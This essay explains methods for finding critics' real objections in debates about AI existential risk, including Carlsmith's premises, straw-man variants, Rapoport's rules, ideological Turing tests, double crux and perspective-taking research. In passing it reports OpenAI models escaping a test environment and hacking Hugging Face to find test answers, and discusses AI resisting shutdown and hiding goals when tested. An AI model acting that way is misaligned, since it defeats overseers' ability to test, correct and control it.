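# How to find out what critics actually object to in debates about AI risk

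## What a critic's real objection is and how it gets misstated

For more than two decades, people have argued over whether artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. People who are concerned think such a catastrophe is likely enough to need urgent action. Sceptics think it is unlikely, or that the arguments for it fail, though many of them worry about other harms from AI, such as surveillance or lost jobs. Each side complains that the other attacks positions it does not hold. The complaint is sometimes fair and sometimes a way to dodge criticism, and one can only tell which by knowing what the particular critic believes. Researchers have tried to find out by interviewing critics, surveying them, asking them for probabilities, having them work with their opponents and studying their published work.

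### The argument for catastrophe, step by step

The usual argument has five steps:

1. People build AI systems that outdo humans at most of the work that brings power.
2. Those systems pursue goals of their own.
3. The goals conflict with what people want.
4. People fail to notice or correct this in time.
5. The systems can prevail over human resistance, and do.

Each step is a premise, a claim the argument needs to reach its conclusion. None requires a machine that hates anyone. According to *Loss of control*, an article by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, the case does not depend on AI having goals in any deep psychological sense. A system only needs to represent an outcome, plan towards it and adapt to obstacles. The conflict in step 3 usually rests on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as resources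 and self-preservation, because those help with almost any goal. A system whose makers dislike its goal can expect them to retrain it or switch it off, so it has a reason to prevent both.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out the chain at much greater length, with six premises and a deadline of 2070: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable systems that make and carry out plans and understand what power over people would bring them; (2) there are strong incentives to build and deploy them; (3) it is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive enough to deploy; (4) some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) their power-seeking grows until they have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity;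 and (6) that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so a critic can accept the first three, reject the fourth, and disagree with nothing else in the report.

A sceptic can reject any step in the argument for AI risk. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reduces that argument to two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. The paper describes four futures in which one of these premises is false: scientific barriers stop progress, humanity bans the research, powerful systems have goals that keep them from doing harm, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. A forum post, *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, divides sceptics into five groups, with names like "Fizzlers" and "Solvabilists". Roughly, these are people who expect progress to stall, people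 who doubt that a machine could defeat humanity, people who doubt that it would want to, people who expect engineers to solve the problem, and people who would not be troubled by the end of humanity.

Some objections don't target any of the steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs several arguments from the popular media. The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument attacks step 4, since it relies on people having many chances to intervene. The Distraction Argument, however, objects that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, and someone could make it while thinking all five steps fairly plausible. 80,000 Hours also mention people who think society should not base decisions on unproven arguments of this kind. A better defence of any single premise probably wouldn't change these critics' minds.

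People who are concerned about AI risk also hold different views. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the "decisive" hypothesis, an open takeover by something like an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which AI slowly erodes economic and political structures until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. A sceptic who proved that no machine could seize power would have answered Carlsmith but not refuted the accumulative hypothesis. Authors also define "existential" differently. Cappelen and colleagues include a future in which humans survive but can no longer make meaningful choices, and exclude one in which AI merely holds political control, while Carlsmith includes permanent disempowerment. Both definitions cover futures in which humans survive, so a critic who says only that AI won't kill everyone contradicts neither view.

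### Two sceptics with one conclusion

Suppose two critics, Ana and Ben, both write that AI won't wipe us out. Ana rejects step 1 because she expects progress to stall before any system could outwit governments and armies. Ben accepts step 1 and expects such systems within ten years, but he rejects step 2 because he thinks training will leave them wanting only to do the jobs their makers reward them for.

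A concerned reader answers both with a chart showing that AI systems complete longer and longer software tasks. This gives Ana a reason to reconsider, but Ben already believed the chart, and it doesn't address anything he wrote. Another reader sends them 80,000 Hours' account of an internal evaluation in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and hacked into the company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nobody had asked them to escape. This bears on Ben's claim, because the models did something their makers had not wanted. Ana can reply that a program that can hack into a company is still a long way from one that can defeat an army.

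A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the main dispute. Whether progress stalls may not be Ana's crux, even though she raised it first. She might come to expect very powerful systems and then say that inspectors would catch the dangerous ones. Her first objection was sincere, but she also had another. Cappelen and colleagues compare their four survival stories to stacked slices of Swiss cheese: each story has weaknesses, but humanity survives if any one of them holds true. A sceptic who believes several of the stories will not move far when an opponent refutes one, and the opponent may wrongly take this for stubbornness.

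### Stated and real objections

Ana's case is mild because she could list all her reasons if someone asked, which people often cannot do. A stated objection is the reason a critic gives for rejecting a conclusion. The real objection is the belief that, if it changed, would change the critic's conclusion. The best-known discussion of this gap in the AI risk debate is *Is That Your True Rejection?*, a 2008 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic of the people concerned about AI risk. Yudkowsky wrote that people who heard his ideas about superintelligence often asked why they should believe someone without a PhD. He doubted that a PhD would have helped, and predicted that they would then have asked for tenure at a major university. He thought they rejected the idea at once because it reminded them of science fiction or an end-of-the-world cult, and settled on the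 missing degree only when someone asked them to justify the rejection.

Yudkowsky's real-life example is Eric Drexler, who proposed a form of molecular nanotechnology and heard similar demands. Drexler spent six years writing up the technical details and earning a doctorate, but Yudkowsky had never heard that the people who made the demands changed their minds. This is weak evidence, because it is one anecdote from a man with an interest in showing that his own critics' objections were not their real ones.

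Another difficulty is that Yudkowsky defines a "true" reason as whatever decided the matter when the person first rejected the idea, which need not be what supports their conclusion today. A computer scientist might have dismissed AI risk in 2010 because it sounded like a film plot, then spent ten years developing a serious argument about how training works. If someone refuted that argument now, she might well change her mind. For anyone trying to resolve a disagreement, a critic's current reason matters more than the original one. A commenter under the post added that there need not be a single true objection, since many factors, including credentials, can feed into one estimate.

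The practical advice still holds despite these doubts. Yudkowsky suspected that lasting disagreements come from things that are hard to communicate or expose, such as uncommon technical knowledge, intuitions that are hard to put into words, professional habits, and fear of having been wrong. He wanted both parties to ask themselves whether they had given their true reason. He thought it fair to ask an opponent openly whether an intuition or a professional outlook lay behind the stated reason, but unwise to psychoanalyse opponents in public, because such conversations go bad very fast. This restraint is important because someone who assumes that a stated objection is never the real one has an excuse not to answer it, and the stated objection may be correct. For Ana, a plainer question would be enough: would she worry if progress did not stall?

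### Three kinds of straw man

A straw man is a misstated or weakened version of a view, which someone attacks in place of the view itself. The textbook kind distorts what the opponent said. In *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin identified a second kind, the weak man. Brian Ribeiro's *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) summarises it as misrepresenting the state of a debate by selecting a relatively weak opponent. Aikin and John Casey later added the hollow man, an invented position that the speaker attributes to some vaguely defined group. In *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), they hold that none of the three is a fallacy by itself, since teachers exaggerate and invent bad arguments all the time. The fault is in using them to close a discussion too early or to make the other side look incompetent.

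People often misstate an objection by changing one word or one inference. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody can foresee where such a large technological change will lead, and that every particular outcome, including extinction, is therefore a distant possibility. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who is concerned about AI risk, restated this as the argument that the situation is completely uncertain and therefore it will be fine. One can ask why uncertainty should make extinction a distant possibility rather than a live one, but "it will be fine" is a much sillier conclusion than the one Cowen drew. Alexander did also quote Cowen, so readers could compare the two versions.

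Sceptics do the same. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public figures' arguments into premises, attributes to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen the claim that the case for existential risk contradicts itself, because it requires an AI able to destroy the world yet so limited that code bugs or blind rule-following would derail it. Carlsmith and 80,000 Hours instead describe an AI that understands perfectly well what people want but has no desire to provide it. 80,000 Hours compare it to a historian who can explain how slave owners justified slavery without being tempted to agree. The contradiction arises only if this indifference is mistaken for stupidity. Older illustrations, such as the machine that turns the world into paperclips because someone asked it for paperclips, do invite Andreessen's reading, so he may have misread in good faith.

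Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* quotes a commenter who objects that nothing in the algorithms is "becoming self aware". The argument for AI risk doesn't require a system to be conscious, but it does require one that can model itself and its situation. If the commenter means that second kind of self-awareness, the disagreement is real.

A hostile critic can still describe an argument accurately. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* is part of a series that links ideas of this kind to eugenics, but it correctly reports that the machine in the argument would kill people without hating them, because it could use their atoms for something else.

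A weak man can consist entirely of accurate quotations, which makes it harder to spot. 80,000 Hours answers the objection that present methods will not produce human-level AI by citing a 2022 claim by the AI scientist Yann LeCun that models like ChatGPT would never be able to predict what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table. Many models now can. But one wrong prediction is poor evidence against critics' other claims about these methods, such as that planning will require a new architecture. 80,000 Hours concludes only that other critiques might fail in the same way, and it gives further reasons, so the example is more a convenient choice than a fallacy.

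On the other side, a reader commenting at Human Progress judges the AI alignment movement by Yudkowsky's proposal that states should be willing to bomb data centres, even if doing so raises the risk of nuclear conflict. Yudkowsky did propose this, but people who work on AI safety disagree about whether and when to slow development, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. The proposal is also not one of the five steps, so rejecting it doesn't refute any of them. The commenter's reason for generalising is that respectable people accepted the proposal instead of treating it as disgraceful. Judging the movement by it would be fairer if most of the movement were shown to have responded that way.

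Aikin and Casey treat the phrase "some say" as a telltale sign of a hollow man. The blogger segyges opens a case against AI doom with a similar phrase, "It is sometimes claimed", and then describes people who think that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone and that only a complete ban is rational, without naming any of them. Carlsmith does not fit this description, since he estimated the risk at about 5% and later above 10%. But Yudkowsky comes close to fitting it, so the passage is a weak man with the name left out.

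80,000 Hours do something similar in their list of objections. For several objections they name critics who hold them, but they name nobody who thinks a truly intelligent system would know not to do harmful things. A reader cannot tell who believes this or how they would reply to 80,000 Hours' answer, which is patient and closer to a textbook exercise than to ridicule. Pure hollow men, meaning objections that nobody holds, may be rare in this dispute, because with this many people arguing, somebody usually holds the view.

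Improving an opponent's argument can also misstate it. A steelman is the strongest version of a view that its opponent can build, whether or not anyone holds it. Building one is useful for testing one's own position, but it is an unreliable guide to what someone else thinks. *Don't Feed The Trolls* gives the example of the politician Eric Cantor, who denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended him by arguing that taxes fell overall under Reagan. That claim was easier to defend, but Cantor hadn't made it, and it made the interviewer look wrong when she had been right. Someone who rebuilds Ana's view as a sophisticated theory of oversight may likewise refute the theory without learning anything about what Ana thinks.

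Aikin and Casey (2017) observe in *Straw man* that detecting a misrepresentation requires knowing the correct representation. For a published argument, reading the original is often enough. Anyone can compare Andreessen's self-defeating machine with Carlsmith's premises and see that they differ. Reading is less reliable for finding critics' real objections, because critics seldom write down what would change their minds, and some have never considered the question.

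## Rules proposed for finding and restating an opponent's view

Anyone who cannot find a critic's real objection in print has to learn it another way and then check that they have understood it. The best-known procedures for this are Rapoport's rules, the ideological Turing test and double crux, which differ mainly in who decides whether a restatement is right. The opponent decides under Rapoport's rules, other people who share the opponent's view decide in the ideological Turing test, and the two parties work it out together in double crux.

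### Rapoport's rules

The philosopher Daniel Dennett set out four rules for criticising someone in his 2013 book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*. As The Marginalian's *How to Criticize with Kindness* (2014) quotes them, the critic should:

1. restate the target's position so well that the target thanks the critic and wishes they had put it that way;
2. list points of agreement, especially unusual ones;
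3. mention anything the critic has learned from the target;
4. only then say a word of criticism.

Dennett credited the rules to Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist and game theorist. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy, in LSE's *Rapoport's Rules for critically handling literature and reviewing articles* (2017), calls them Dennett's reconstruction from memory of guidelines that Rapoport never wrote down. But Rapoport had published similar rules in *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960). He asked debaters to state the opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction, describe the conditions under which that position is valid, and look for similarities between themselves and the opponent, including shared faults. He took the first idea from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. Dennett left out the search for similarities and added the rule about learning from the opponent.

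Rapoport's advice to look for the conditions under which a view holds is more useful than a list of agreements. Ben, the sceptic, expects very powerful AI but thinks training will leave it wanting only to do its job. A concerned reader could tell him that this seems right for systems whose makers can check all their work. Ben would then have to say whether he also believes it of systems whose work nobody can check, which would show how far his confidence extends.

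Dennett recommended the rules partly because they make opponents more willing to listen. He also thought that a failed but heroic search for a defensible reading can do more damage than "an angry hatchet job". Neither man thought the rules suited every dispute. Dennett wrote that some people do not deserve such respectful attention, and Rapoport decided during the Vietnam War that his approach was mostly irrelevant to opposing the war, because he did not think anyone could talk this way with a state at war.

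Dennett's first rule has a weakness when the aim is to find out what someone believes. The person whose view is being restated is the only judge of the restatement, and most people enjoy hearing their views improved. If the concerned reader offers Ben a more careful theory of training than his own, he may thank her and adopt it. She would then have changed his view without finding out what it was. It is safer to ask him whether he already held that theory.

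### The ideological Turing test

In the ideological Turing test, a person tries to pass for a supporter of a view they reject, much as a computer in a Turing test tries to pass for a human in conversation. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in June 2011 in response to Paul Krugman, who had told an interviewer that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives cannot explain liberal ones. Bet On It's *The Ideological Turing Test* gives Caplan's full reply. Caplan, a libertarian, thought that among people with good social science doctorates, liberals understood the other side less well. He pointed out that people could measure this instead of taking his word or Krugman's.

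Caplan's design puts him in a chat room with five liberals who have social science doctorates. Liberal readers question all six for an hour and then vote on which one is the impostor. Krugman does the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers as judges. Readers should pick out a perfect imitator about one time in six, as they would by guessing at random. Caplan set no pass mark, but offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. He also wanted to compare intellectuals with other intellectuals rather than with entertainers, and to compare people in the same field.

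The legal scholar Ilya Somin tried an informal version and described the result in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011). He wrote liberal arguments for an audience that knew he was a libertarian, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. Somin's explanation was that the readers were on their guard and that he had left out much of the aggressive rhetoric they expected, which had little to do with how well he understood liberal views. A fair test would hide the writer's identity and have the judges ignore style. Researchers have since run experiments based on Caplan's idea.

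Caplan drew a further conclusion that is risky to apply to the AI debate. He thought a position is more likely to be correct if nearly everyone who learns to explain it comes to agree with it, and less likely if people can explain it properly and still reject it. But people who are convinced by the first argument they hear for AI catastrophe have more reason to keep reading, so most of those who can explain the case in detail would believe it even if it were weak. The same problem applies to technical objections that only committed sceptics bother to master.

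The test also measures how well someone knows a group rather than a particular person. Ana, the sceptic who expects AI progress to stall, shares Ben's conclusion but disagrees with him about nearly everything else. Someone who can imitate Ana might fool a panel of sceptics without understanding Ben at all. And the judges can only compare an answer with the reasons that sceptics usually give, so an impostor can pass by repeating those reasons even if they are not the sceptics' real objections.

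### Double crux

Double crux looks for the belief that a particular disagreement depends on. The Center for Applied Rationality, or CFAR, which teaches reasoning skills at workshops, developed it, and its instructor Duncan Sabien wrote the main descriptions. Suppose one person believes a statement A and the other rejects it. They look for a second statement B that meets three conditions:

- they disagree about B as well;
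- the person who believes A would give it up on learning that B was false;
- the person who rejects A would accept it on learning that B was true.

B should also be more concrete than A and easier to check. The procedure has five steps: find a disagreement, define it precisely, look for cruxes, imagine that B is true and then that it is false to see whether one's mind would really change (Sabien calls this "resonating"), and repeat.

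The reasoning behind double crux is that people know their own beliefs better than their opponents do, but have an incentive to hide them in an ordinary argument. Sabien's *Double Crux* describes a debater who buries the real crux in a list of eleven supporting points, hoping that the opponent will waste time on the others. Two people who want the truth can save effort by telling each other which points their beliefs depend on. CFAR asks both to accept that they may be wrong, assume good faith, believe the question has a true answer, and feel some curiosity. If only one of them knows the method and the other is already angry, a request to discuss underlying reasons can sound like a trap. CFAR advises the person who knows the method to reveal their own doubts first and ask what the other person sees that they have missed.

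There is little evidence about how well this method works. Sabien writes that it has had some preliminary success but "has yet to receive formal study". *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* says the method had not spread beyond circles close to CFAR, and suggests that it may be too confusing to learn without a teacher and many examples.

### A double crux on AI risk

Suppose Ben tries the method with Clara, who is concerned about AI risk.

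One proposed rule is to find a disagreement, and a difference in confidence is enough to start with. For example, Clara puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 50%, and Ben puts it at 1%.

In the "define it" step, Clara and Ben agree to count both extinction and a permanent loss of human control as catastrophes. CFAR recommends arguing about actions where possible, so they choose a policy as statement A: governments should stop companies from building more capable AI until someone can check what goals it has. Clara supports the policy and Ben opposes it.

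*Look for cruxes.* Each lists what would change their mind, without seeing the other's list. Clara writes that she would stop supporting the ban if training reliably produced only the goals that developers intend, or if dangerous systems were many decades away. Ben writes that he would support it if training often produced other goals and developers could not remove them. Both lists mention training, so their candidate for B is that training often gives capable systems goals that developers did not intend and cannot remove.

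*Imagine the answer.* Ben supposes that B is true and notices that he would still oppose the ban because he expects rival countries to ignore it, a reason he had not written down. He and Clara change A to a ban that all the leading countries enforce. They find that Ben would now support the ban if B were true, and Clara would stop supporting it if B were false.

Ben and Clara repeat the process because B is still too vague to check. Clara mentions the OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment to look for the answers. Ben replies that they did it to get a good score, which training had rewarded, and that better rewards would fix the problem. So they narrow the question to how often a model trained not to break out still does so in unfamiliar kinds of test. Ben predicts less than once in 1,000 runs, and Clara predicts more than once in 100. Ben says that a rate as high as Clara's would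 convince him of B. But Clara realises that a rate as low as Ben's would not reassure her, because a system with hidden goals would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test. The question is a crux only for Ben until they add the condition that the model must be unable to tell the test from real work, which makes it a double crux.

Clara and Ben still disagree about the ban, and perhaps nobody can build such a test yet. But they have succeeded by Sabien's standard, because both now accept the same if-then statements: if models keep breaking out under those conditions, the leading countries should stop, and if models almost never do, the countries should not. Clara has also learned that Ben has a second objection, about rival countries, which he would have raised as soon as she won the first argument.

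At this point Ben and Clara might do better to stop talking and read. A commenter under Sabien's chapter describes people using double crux to debate something much like whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. None of them knew any medicine, but they kept examining their own beliefs for one they could test instead of opening a textbook. Ben and Clara could make the same mistake about how companies train and test models.

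### When two people share no crux

Clara then tries the method with Ana, without success. Suppose the argument for catastrophe needs three premises: very capable systems arrive, they pursue harmful goals, and nobody stops them in time. Assuming any earlier premises are true, Clara gives each premise an 80% chance and Ana gives each 20%.

| | Clara | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all three premises are true | 51% | 0.8% |
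| After learning that one premise is true | 64% | 4% |
| After learning that two are true | 80% | 20% |
| After learning that any one is false | 0% | 0% |

Every premise is a crux for Clara, because if any of them failed she would stop expecting a catastrophe by this route. None is a crux for Ana, because proving one to her multiplies her estimate by five but she still thinks a catastrophe very unlikely. This mismatch will often occur when one person accepts an argument with several necessary steps and the other doubts more than one of them. The reverse can also occur, when a concerned person expects catastrophe by more than one route.

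If Clara has clear cruxes and Ana does not, CFAR says they can work on Clara's, so Ana could try to change Clara's mind even though Clara has no quick way to change Ana's. If each has about eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough to change her mind, CFAR says they should say so and carry on. Clara can also ask which premise would change Ana's view the most. Forecasting studies similarly measure cruxes by the expected size of the change.

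Whether a premise is a crux for Ana also depends on which conclusion they are discussing. A rise from 0.8% to 4% would not make her expect a catastrophe, but she might think a 4% risk justifies strict rules for AI companies. The premise could then be a crux for the policy even though it is not one for her prediction, which is another reason to argue about actions.

### Charity and steelmanning

Philosophers have an older rule for understanding other people, the principle of charity. Neil Wilson named it in the late 1950s, while asking how to tell whom a speaker means by a name. Suppose a man says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March and was married to Boadicea. Wilson's rule is to choose the person for whom the most statements are true, so the man means Julius Caesar and is wrong about the wife. W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson later used versions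 of the principle to explain how people understand each other's words and thoughts in general. In the study of argument, it usually means reading an argument in its strongest plausible form.

These versions can conflict. The commenter's objection that nothing in the algorithms is becoming self-aware is easier to defend on one reading of "self aware" and more relevant to AI risk on the other. A reader cannot use charity to work out which reading the commenter meant, but could probably find out by asking him.

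Stevens (2025), in *Avoiding toxic charity in argumentation*, distinguishes two kinds of charity. What she calls egocentric charity makes an argument strong by the interpreter's standards, while emic charity makes it strong by the arguer's own. She thinks only a combination of the two avoids harm. The emic kind matters most for learning someone's real objection. Clara needs the reasoning that persuades Ben, even if it would never persuade her. *The Dialectical Principle of Charity* (Pruś and Sikora, 2023) turns charity into steps that two people follow during an argument to check that they understand each other. This is close to Rapoport's first rule.

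Steelmanning lets the reader replace an opponent's argument with a better one. Rob Bensinger's *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022) argues that people should do this occasionally, not as a standard courtesy. Bensinger, who is concerned about AI risk, would rather people look for cruxes and try to pass each other's ideological Turing tests, judged on substance, not jargon. His main reason is that what someone believes is a question of fact, and looking for the most respectable version of the belief gives the wrong answer. It also makes the other person's mistakes harder to notice. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, who finds that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views".

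Bensinger likes the word "charity" even less, because it conflates being friendly with having accurate beliefs about someone. It also lets anyone whose claim leads to an absurd conclusion call the critic uncharitable without saying what the claim did mean. He admits that the vagueness has some use, because people can drop a false view without embarrassment by saying they meant the better version all along.

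*On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, a reply from 2024, makes a good case for reversing Bensinger's ranking. Someone deciding whether to worry about AI needs to know whether the best objections succeed, even if no living sceptic has thought of them. This may matter more in the AI debate than elsewhere. People who found the first arguments for AI risk unconvincing had little reason to spend years on the subject, so the objections they published may be weaker than the ones they could have developed. A concerned reader who answers only the published objections could miss one that would have proved her wrong.

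This is a strong reason to build steelmen, but not to attribute them to anyone. Bensinger's post includes a suggestion from Yudkowsky for building one without attributing it. Clara can tell Ana which claim resembling Ana's seems most plausible on Clara's own assumptions, and ask whether Ana would accept that version. If Ana says no, Clara has at least learned where they differ.

### The iron man

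Aikin and Casey call an improved version of someone's argument an iron man, and think it can be as misleading as a straw man. In *Don't Feed The Trolls*, they describe one person making an argument that cannot be defended and a second replacing it with one that can, often in front of an audience. One of their examples is a church that pickets soldiers' funerals and says that God is punishing America for tolerating homosexuality. A sympathetic listener explains that the protesters are really suggesting that a nation's fate depends on its moral character. That claim may be worth discussing, but it has little to do with what the protesters said.

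They accept some improvements to an opponent's argument. For example, a teacher who turns a student's clumsy remark about John Rawls into a respectable objection shows the student how to do better. They think an iron man goes wrong when the rebuilt argument is unlikely to be relevant or to succeed, when it would take up time needed for clearer issues, when answering it would encourage the speaker to produce more bad arguments, or when it makes earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man.

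The last of these matters most here, because it turns generosity to one person into unfairness to another. *The Paradox of Charity* makes the same point about argument analysis in general, and proposes using the principle of charity much less. Suppose a columnist writes that machines will come to hate us, and a sceptic replies that machines do not feel hatred. A defender then accuses the sceptic of attacking a straw man, saying the columnist was talking about instrumental convergence. But the sceptic had answered exactly what the columnist wrote. People can also credit sceptics with better arguments than they made. Andreessen's claim that the case for AI risk contradicts itself would be stronger if he had said that a machine able to understand people so well should be easy to instruct. Crediting him with that argument would make readers who had pointed out his actual mistake look careless.

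The other three conditions are easier to abuse. *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (Aikin and Casey, 2016) uses the iron man to mark the limits of open-mindedness. There are such limits, since nobody can answer everyone, but applying them requires judging in advance that an argument is not worth rebuilding. A concerned reader who has already decided that sceptics are ignorant will make that judgment very quickly, as will a sceptic who thinks AI risk is a cult.

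### What the procedures assume

Rapoport's first rule and double crux work only if the opponent is available to answer. The ideological Turing test needs only people who share the opponent's view, and steelmanning needs no one else, which helps explain why it is so common. Opponents often decline when asked. Readers commenting under Caplan (2011) immediately predicted that Krugman would not take part. Those who agree may also be unusual. A sceptic who will spend an afternoon comparing cruxes is probably more open to persuasion than one who ignores the email, so what the first says may not apply to the second.

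These rules assume that the opponent is candid. Double crux depends on this most heavily, because it asks people to point out where their own case is weakest. Candour is riskier for someone with an audience, an employer or donors to think about. This applies equally to an AI company executive and the head of a charity that raises money to prevent AI catastrophe. A researcher can partly test for candour by comparing public statements with anonymous answers, or by offering a bet. A mismatch would suggest that someone is holding back in public, but a match would not prove that they are candid.

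*Opponents know their own reasons.* This can be tested more directly. A critic writes down what would change their mind and by how much, and someone later checks whether it did. Sabien accepts that two people may settle B and find that one of them has not changed their mind about A. AI offers many chances to run this test, because systems often do things that sceptics or concerned people had said were years away. But the result can be ambiguous, because a critic who does not change their mind may have misjudged their own reasons, never been candid about them, or found a new reason since.

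To test whether a view reduces to a few premises, one can ask for the probability of catastrophe if each premise were certainly true and then if it were certainly false, as in the table for Clara and Ana. If the probability changes little whichever premise is varied, the view rests on many small considerations or on something outside the list. Another commenter under Sabien's chapter pointed out that people may adopt the consensus of a culture they trust without an explicit justification. For example, the crux for someone who worries about AI because famous scientists do is a belief about the scientists. Other disagreements, such as the one over whether present harms deserve attention first, are partly about values. If a dispute continues after both people have agreed on the probabilities, that is good evidence that the probabilities were not the cause.

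No test shows that a critic has run out of objections. Ben discovered his worry about rival countries only when he imagined losing the argument about training. Clara can keep asking what he would think if each new point were settled too. Even if he eventually says he would agree with her, he is only predicting what he would think.

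## Experiments on asking people what they think and guessing it

Clara can ask Ana what she thinks, or she can try to imagine the question from Ana's side. Psychologists call the second method perspective-taking. Eyal, Steffel and Epley call the first perspective-getting in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018). They ran 25 experiments on how well people predict each other's thoughts and feelings, and the last one compared the two methods directly. Like nearly all the controlled evidence, their results come from topics far removed from AI.

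### Imagining and asking

Eyal and colleagues described one of their tests to each of 336 online workers, and 68% predicted that telling people to put themselves in the other person's shoes would improve accuracy. In the tests, participants judged emotions from photographs, tried to tell fake smiles from real ones, looked for lies, or predicted which films, jokes and opinions a partner or a stranger would like. Across all 25 experiments, people who received the instruction did slightly worse than the control groups, by 0.23 of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). Few of the experiments gave a clear result on their own, and in one with fake smiles the instructed group did better, so the researchers claim only that imagining another person's perspective does not reliably improve accuracy.

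Participants did make the effort. In the tests with photographs and videos, they took longer and found the work harder than the control groups did. In a puzzle about where a girl would look for her violin, they also relied less on facts that they knew and she didn't. But whatever they used instead of their own point of view was no more accurate. Eyal and colleagues think some earlier experiments hid this problem by using issues on which the two sides plainly disagreed. On such issues, anyone who stops assuming that others agree with them will score better without learning anything about the other side. That wouldn't help Clara, who already knows that Ana disagrees with her and needs to find out which premise Ana rejects.

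The final experiment used 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how the other would rate 20 statements about tastes and opinions on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements, and a control group used whatever strategy they liked. The partners then answered in separate places.

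| Preparation | Average error (points) | Answers predicted exactly, out of 20 | Answers they thought they had predicted exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choice of strategy | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

As the researchers admit, it is unsurprising that people predict answers better after hearing them. Even so, those who asked about everything got fewer than half exactly right, partly because they had to turn a spoken opinion into a number. The groups were about equally confident on a scale from 0 to 10, and the number of answers people thought they had got right had almost no relation to the number they actually got right (a correlation of 0.15, which could easily be chance). If this holds for arguments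 about AI, Clara's feeling that she understands Ana is poor evidence that she does.

People who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. This partly reflects the choice of questions, because the questionnaire's designers had picked statements for which knowing someone's opinion on one helps little in guessing their opinion on another. Opinions about AI risk may be similar. If Clara asks Ana only about the pace of progress, she may learn nothing about whether Ana trusts inspectors to catch dangerous systems.

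The experiment was small, with about 20 couples in each group. Asking may also have affected the people who asked, since couples who had talked through the whole list gave more similar opinions afterwards than the control couples did. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a 2019 review by Epley and Eyal, also recommends asking as the most widely effective method, but two of the same researchers wrote it, so it is not independent support.

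Imagining an opponent's perspective may do more harm than good. Epley warns in *Be Mindwise* that it can drive two sides in a conflict further apart. Eyal and colleagues describe earlier competitive negotiations in which people who adopted their opponent's perspective overestimated how selfishly the opponent would act.

### How opponents exaggerate their differences

Psychologists call the tendency to think that two sides disagree more than they do false polarisation. *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (Robinson, Keltner and colleagues, 1995) is a well-known demonstration. In the summer of 1989, the researchers asked 66 strongly pro-choice and 22 strongly pro-life students in a psychology class what would happen if American courts restricted abortion. The students also guessed how many people on each side would agree with them. Pro-choice students guessed that about 25% of the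 pro-life students would expect more women to die from illegal abortions, but 82% did.

The researchers also recruited 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life members of campus groups, who rated their sympathy for the women in six stories about abortion. The real gap between the groups was 2.0 points, but pro-choice members guessed 3.3 and pro-life members guessed 3.7. Both groups exaggerated their own side's views as well as the other's, so hostility towards opponents does not fully explain the mistake.

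Their second study was about a 1986 incident in the New York neighbourhood of Howard Beach, in which a car killed a young Black man as he fled from a group of white pursuers. Twenty-three liberal and 20 conservative students rated how much they believed a dozen disputed statements about the case. On a scale from 0 (most hostile to the victim) to 100 (most hostile to the pursuers), liberals averaged 63 and conservatives 54. The gap was 9 points, but each side guessed about 36, and 16 politically neutral students guessed 41. Conservatives expected the average conservative to be more hostile to the victim than any of the 20 actually was. Neutral students also overestimated the gap, so asking a bystander about a dispute is not necessarily safer than asking the people in it.

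The students also rated what had influenced their judgments. Both liberals and conservatives thought that political ideology had affected other people, including those on their own side, more than themselves. Robinson and colleagues call the underlying attitude naive realism. People assume that they see the facts as they are, and conclude that anyone who sees them differently must be biased. Arguments about AI often show this attitude, as when a concerned writer explains scepticism as wishful thinking or a sceptic explains concern as a fascination with apocalypse. Either explanation might be true of some people, but the experiment gives a reason not to trust it just because it comes to mind easily.

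False polarisation, in which opponents overestimate how much they disagree, does not occur on every question. When Robinson and colleagues asked students whether families would adopt most unwanted babies if abortion became harder to get, 57% of pro-life students and 12% of pro-choice students said yes, and neither side overestimated that gap.

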